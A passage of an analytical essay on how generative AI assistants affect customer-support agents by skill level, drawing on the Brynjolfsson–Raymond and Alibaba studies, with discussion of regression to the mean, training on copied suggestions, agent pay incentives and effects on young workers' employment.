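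In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report from interviews afterward that technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. They cut calls to action and phrases that sounded like marketing, and they shortened articles that needed to be long for search engines. Candelon and Bojinov attribute this to a lack of the tacit knowledge that comes with experience in a field. The drafts apparently contained useful know-how that the specialists did not recognize and so removed.

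This is a reason for caution about the support study, because an assistant can contain good practices that its users never learn. But new support agents are better placed to learn than the technology staff at IG were. They are learning their own job and can see how customers react in one chat after another, while the IG experiment covered a single article. Still, an agent can send a suggestion unchanged without knowing why it is good, which helps the customer but transfers little if any knowledge to the agent.

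### The best reply to the objection

Evidence that general-purpose AI can help weaker workers most doesn't show that the AI's general training is what helped them in customer support. GPT-4 could draft a product plan from its general training, but GPT-3 in 2020 could hardly have known how to fix a fault in one company's payroll software. The assistant must have learned whatever it got right about such problems from the company's chats or found it in the company's documentation. Documentation reaches agents mainly as links, so a good deal of the content in the suggested replies probably comes from what earlier agents wrote.

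At the support center, less skilled agents gained most in both quality and speed, but this pattern does not always hold. In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly gave employees of Slovakia's central bank access to generative AI. Less skilled workers gained most in quality, but more skilled workers gained most in efficiency.

General models also fail at tasks that depend on subtle cues. In a second part of the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants had to combine spreadsheet data with hints in interview notes. About 84 percent of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 71 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it. Diagnosing a customer's technical problem from a vague description is a similar task, and an assistant that helps with it may well have needed examples from people who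 were good at it.

This reply makes it plausible that know-how passed from some agents to others. It gives less support to the claims that the know-how came from the top agents in particular and that they could not have explained it. The AI firm could have examined the first of these claims without a second rollout. It could have trained two models on the same chats, one with the extra weight on top performers and one without, and checked which came closer to what top agents wrote in chats that neither model had seen.

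## Why the most skilled agents gain little, and their role as a source of training data

If the assistant passes on what the best agents do, they should gain little from it themselves. To see who gained, Brynjolfsson and colleagues split agents into fifths by their skill index over the three months before they got the assistant. The index combines speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction.

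| Skill before the assistant | Gain in resolutions per hour | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.62 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.14 |

The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent. For the most skilled fifth, the estimated gain is 0.015 with a standard error of 0.065, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.14. This rules out a gain near the average of 0.30, but not a small gain or loss.

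The three middle groups gained about the same, so nearly all the difference in gains comes from the lowest and highest fifths. Agents in the second-highest fifth were already better than most of their colleagues and still solved 0.26 more problems an hour. They would have learned little from a model that had picked up only average habits, so their gain modestly supports the idea that the model learned from better agents. Faster typing could also explain their gain, but it should have helped the highest fifth too.

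The assistant did change how the top agents worked. Their chats took as long as before, but they handled slightly more of them per hour, while their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. These changes can cancel out in the main measure, problems solved per hour. For example, a hypothetical agent who goes from 3 chats an hour with 90 percent solved to 3.1 chats with 87 percent solved still solves about 2.7 problems an hour, but leaves a third more customers with unsolved problems. Agents with more than a year of tenure had similar small declines in quality.

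### Explanations for the missing gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that top agents gain little because the assistant shows them their own practices. That would explain a gain of zero but not a drop in quality, since advice an agent already follows shouldn't make the work worse. They offer two further explanations for the drop. The suggestions may distract top agents, or may tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The second explanation fits these numbers better, because distracted agents would probably not handle more chats.

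Top agents may also have had little room to improve. Someone who already solves nearly every problem can't raise that share much, however good the advice. But speed has no such obvious limit, and a lack of room to improve can't explain a decline. It could also keep top agents from gaining even if the model had learned nothing from them, so the absence of a gain is weak evidence that the model did learn from them.

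Part of the pattern could be regression to the mean. Three months of scores reflect luck as well as skill, and customer satisfaction is especially noisy because it comes from a random survey that only some customers answer. Agents in the highest fifth have often had a lucky spell, and those in the lowest fifth an unlucky one, so the top group's scores would fall and the bottom group's would rise even without a new tool.

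The regression only partly guards against this. It compares each agent's results after they got the assistant with their average over all earlier months, including those before the ranking period. But the paper's chat counts imply that the average agent had only four or five earlier months in the data, so the three used for the ranking make up much of that average. The regression also has no separate time trend for each skill group, so it doesn't compare top agents with equally ranked colleagues who lacked the assistant.

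To check whether scores were drifting back to average, Raymond and her coauthors plotted average resolutions per hour for the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents before and after the agents got the assistant. With such drift, the top third's line should have fallen. All three lines rose, and the researchers saw no strong evidence of drift.

That rise seems at odds with the estimated gain of almost zero for the most skilled fifth of agents. Both can be true, because the raw lines include the improvement that normally comes with tenure, while the regression removes it. But that improvement could also hide a drift back toward the average, so the rising line doesn't rule out drift. A better check would be to apply the same ranking to agents who never got the assistant and see whether the top fifth's performance fell over the following months.

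The longest-serving agents also gained almost nothing, and grouping agents by tenure does not depend on their past scores. Drift probably exaggerates the gap between the highest and lowest fifths, but it is unlikely to have created all of it.

Even if the best agents truly gained nothing, that result would depend on how good the assistant was. In the earlier example of three workers who score 1, 2 and 3 on a task, a tool that scores 2.5 does nothing for the best worker. A tool that scores 4 raises all three to 4, so even the best worker gains, though the weakest gains most. A model trained on many strong agents could outperform each of them, since no single agent has met every kind of problem. Top agents could therefore be the source of the model's knowledge and still gain from using it. They gain nothing only if the model is no better than they are, which may well have been true of a GPT-3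 tool in 2020.

### The Alibaba experiment

A randomized experiment in China found a similar pattern, but with a worse result for the most skilled agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents who handle refunds, exchanges and delivery problems by chat on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. For four weeks from January 23, 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents, while 3,045 others worked without it. All had less than a year of tenure. The data cover about 2.56 million chats and 390,000 customer ratings, including those from the four weeks before the experiment. The average chat lasted under eight minutes, and agents usually had two or three open at once.

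Alibaba built the assistant on its Qwen language models and trained it on service chats, order details and customer information. Ni and colleagues do not mention giving extra weight to chats by top performers. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents used its suggestions in 22 percent of chats.

On average, access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 8 percent and total chat time by 1 percent. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, about 38 percent, did not change. Ni and colleagues attribute this to company rules, which limited the solutions agents could offer with or without AI.

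They then split agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. The table gives the effect of access to the assistant. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| Earlier rating | Chats using a suggestion | Time to identify problem | Chat time | Rating, in points | Dissatisfied customers, in percentage points | Repeat contacts, in percentage points |
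|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.81 | −21.5 | 0.0* |
| Second fifth | 25% | −11.0% | −1.6%* | +0.19 | −5.1 | −0.1* |
| Middle fifth | 22% | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −2.1 | −0.2* |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | −7.4% | +0.3%* | −0.02* | +0.7* | −0.3* |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −4.0% | +1.3%* | −0.28 | +7.0 | +0.9 |

Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted the way top agents handled several chats at once. They estimate that using it for every chat would increase the time these agents spent away from a chat, in other conversations, by about 24 percent, a marginally significant result, and would increase their total reply time by 9 percent. The delays came later in the chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions. More customers also returned within ten minutes.

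The experiment offers little evidence that top agents relied too much on the assistant. They used it less than half as often as the lowest fifth, and in a later survey high performers were more skeptical of it. Distraction therefore seems a more likely explanation than overreliance, at least at Alibaba. The cause may have been different at the American company, where top agents followed suggestions about as often as others and handled slightly more chats.

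The estimates for the highest and lowest fifths are probably too large, for the same reason as in the American study. The ratings used to sort agents into fifths also served as the baseline for measuring change. Agents averaged about 37 ratings each in that period, and individual ratings vary so widely that luck alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points, roughly the size of the decline in the highest fifth. The regression, as the paper describes it, has no separate trend for each fifth, although one could have been estimated from the control group. Comparing agents in the highest fifth who had the assistant with those in the same fifth who did not would deal with the problem. The increase in repeat contacts is less vulnerable because agents were not sorted on that measure, but it is under one percentage point.

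The experiment weakens the case that the American results depend on top performers' knowledge. Weaker agents again gained most, although the description of the training doesn't suggest that it emphasized the best chats. The top fifth were also relatively new agents with good ratings, so their results are weak evidence about veterans with years of tacit knowledge.

### When the model learns from its own suggestions

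Top agents at the American software company gained little from the assistant, but they followed more of its suggestions as time went on, at about the same pace as weaker agents. Their chats also went into the training data for later versions of the model. When a top agent sends a suggested reply unchanged, the reply is recorded as the agent's, though the model wrote it. If the developer gives that chat extra weight, the next version is trained to repeat the previous version's output.

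The most skilled agents may be writing fewer replies of their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that this could reduce the quality and variety of the solutions available for training, and leave future models worse at new problems. Old chats don't contain the fix for a bug that appeared last week, so somebody has to work it out first, and these agents are the most likely to do so.

The assistant's design limits the danger somewhat. It makes no suggestions on topics with too little training data, so agents still have to answer the newest questions themselves. The AI firm also records which suggestions agents copy, and could leave those messages out of training or give them less weight. A skilled agent's edits to a suggestion may also be useful, because they show where the agent thought the model was wrong.

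The authors found no sign that the model got worse during the study. They compared the gains that agents who joined early, midway and late in the rollout made in their first month with the assistant. The AI firm updated the model with new data at most once a month, so later joiners started with a newer version. Their gains were similar to those of earlier joiners.

This check could miss a decline for several reasons:

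- The rollout took less than a year, and early versions must have relied mostly on chats that agents had written without AI. Copied suggestions had little time to build up in the training data.
- More data could have improved the model on common problems while it got worse on new ones, leaving the average unchanged.
- Late joiners were different agents working in different months, so a change in who joined could hide a change in the model.
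- In the November 2024 version of the paper, the graph that should show resolutions per hour has the same axis label and scale as the one for customer satisfaction. The check on the main measure appears to be missing.

The authors acknowledge that the company's products and customer questions were also fairly stable. Losing original solutions would matter more where software or rules change quickly.

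### Pay for agents whose chats train the model

The software company pays most agents an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching targets such as chats per hour or resolution rate. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay. The researchers had no pay records, but managers thought some agents had probably earned more with the assistant's help. Managers also warned that the company commonly raises targets when too many agents meet them.

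Economists call it a ratchet effect when an employer raises targets because output has risen, and it could hurt top agents most. A weak agent who solves 36 percent more problems may come out ahead even after the target goes up. An agent in the highest fifth, whose output hasn't changed, would do worse against the new target than the old one. The agents who supplied the best examples could then lose pay because their colleagues had learned from them. The study has no evidence that this happened, but agents who expected it would have a reason not to share what they know.

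Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that an agent's productivity now includes both the customers the agent helps and the training data the agent's chats provide. The usual bonuses reward only the first. An agent's good solution can help thousands of later customers through the model, even after the agent has left, but the agent's bonus reflects only one chat. The researchers therefore suggest that incentives for contributing to model training "could be important," but they don't propose a particular scheme.

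Such a scheme would have to price a contribution that is hard to isolate. Paying per chat would reward volume, and speed bonuses already encourage agents to accept the AI's suggestion when it is adequate. A company could instead pay for replies that differ from the suggestion and solve the problem, but agents might then reword good suggestions to collect the money. A company could also make contributing a job in itself. One manager told the researchers that some contact centers already have high-skill agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

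An agent whose skill is tacit can't explain it in a manual, however large the bonus, but can still demonstrate it in chats. Paying agents for good example chats could therefore capture knowledge that paying them for written advice would miss.

### The contrast with young workers' jobs

Another study Brynjolfsson co-wrote, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), seems to point the other way. It uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

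The payroll study proposes one possible mechanism, in which AI substitutes for the codified knowledge young workers bring from school and complements the tacit knowledge experienced workers build up in practice. The three authors hold this view as a hypothesis. In an earlier version, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they wrote that AI "may be less capable of replacing tacit knowledge."

To examine this, they scored occupations on codified knowledge, measured mainly by required education, and on tacit knowledge, measured mainly by required work experience and on-the-job training. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those where tacit knowledge matters more. The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant when they control for the share of college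 graduates, but the result for tacit knowledge holds up. They caution that neither result shows cause and effect, and that some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT.

Part of the conflict disappears because the two studies measure different things. A new agent can become more productive while the company hires fewer new agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond estimate that the software company could handle the same number of customer problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. Whether it would cut jobs depends on demand, since better support might lead more customers to ask for help. They have no data on hiring or wages at the company and leave the question open.

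Few occupations leave as complete a record as customer support, where chats are saved with known outcomes. A manager's sense of when to push a colleague, or a mechanic's feel for a worn part, is rarely written down along with whether it worked. AI might therefore capture tacit knowledge in customer support but still replace it poorly in most other work.

There is still disagreement over how AI assistants affect the value of experience. If assistants spread experts' tacit knowledge, beginners with AI should become closer substitutes for experienced workers, and employers should have less reason to prefer experience. The payroll data suggest that this has not happened across the economy so far. But the data can't show whether it happened among support agents, because the experience an occupation requires is a poor measure of the gap between its best and average workers. A top support agent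 may have a great deal of tacit knowledge even though the job requires little experience to enter.

Both lines of research also bear on the supply of training data. Today's top agents were once beginners. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, fewer people will develop the skills that later models need to learn from, even if today's experienced workers keep their jobs.
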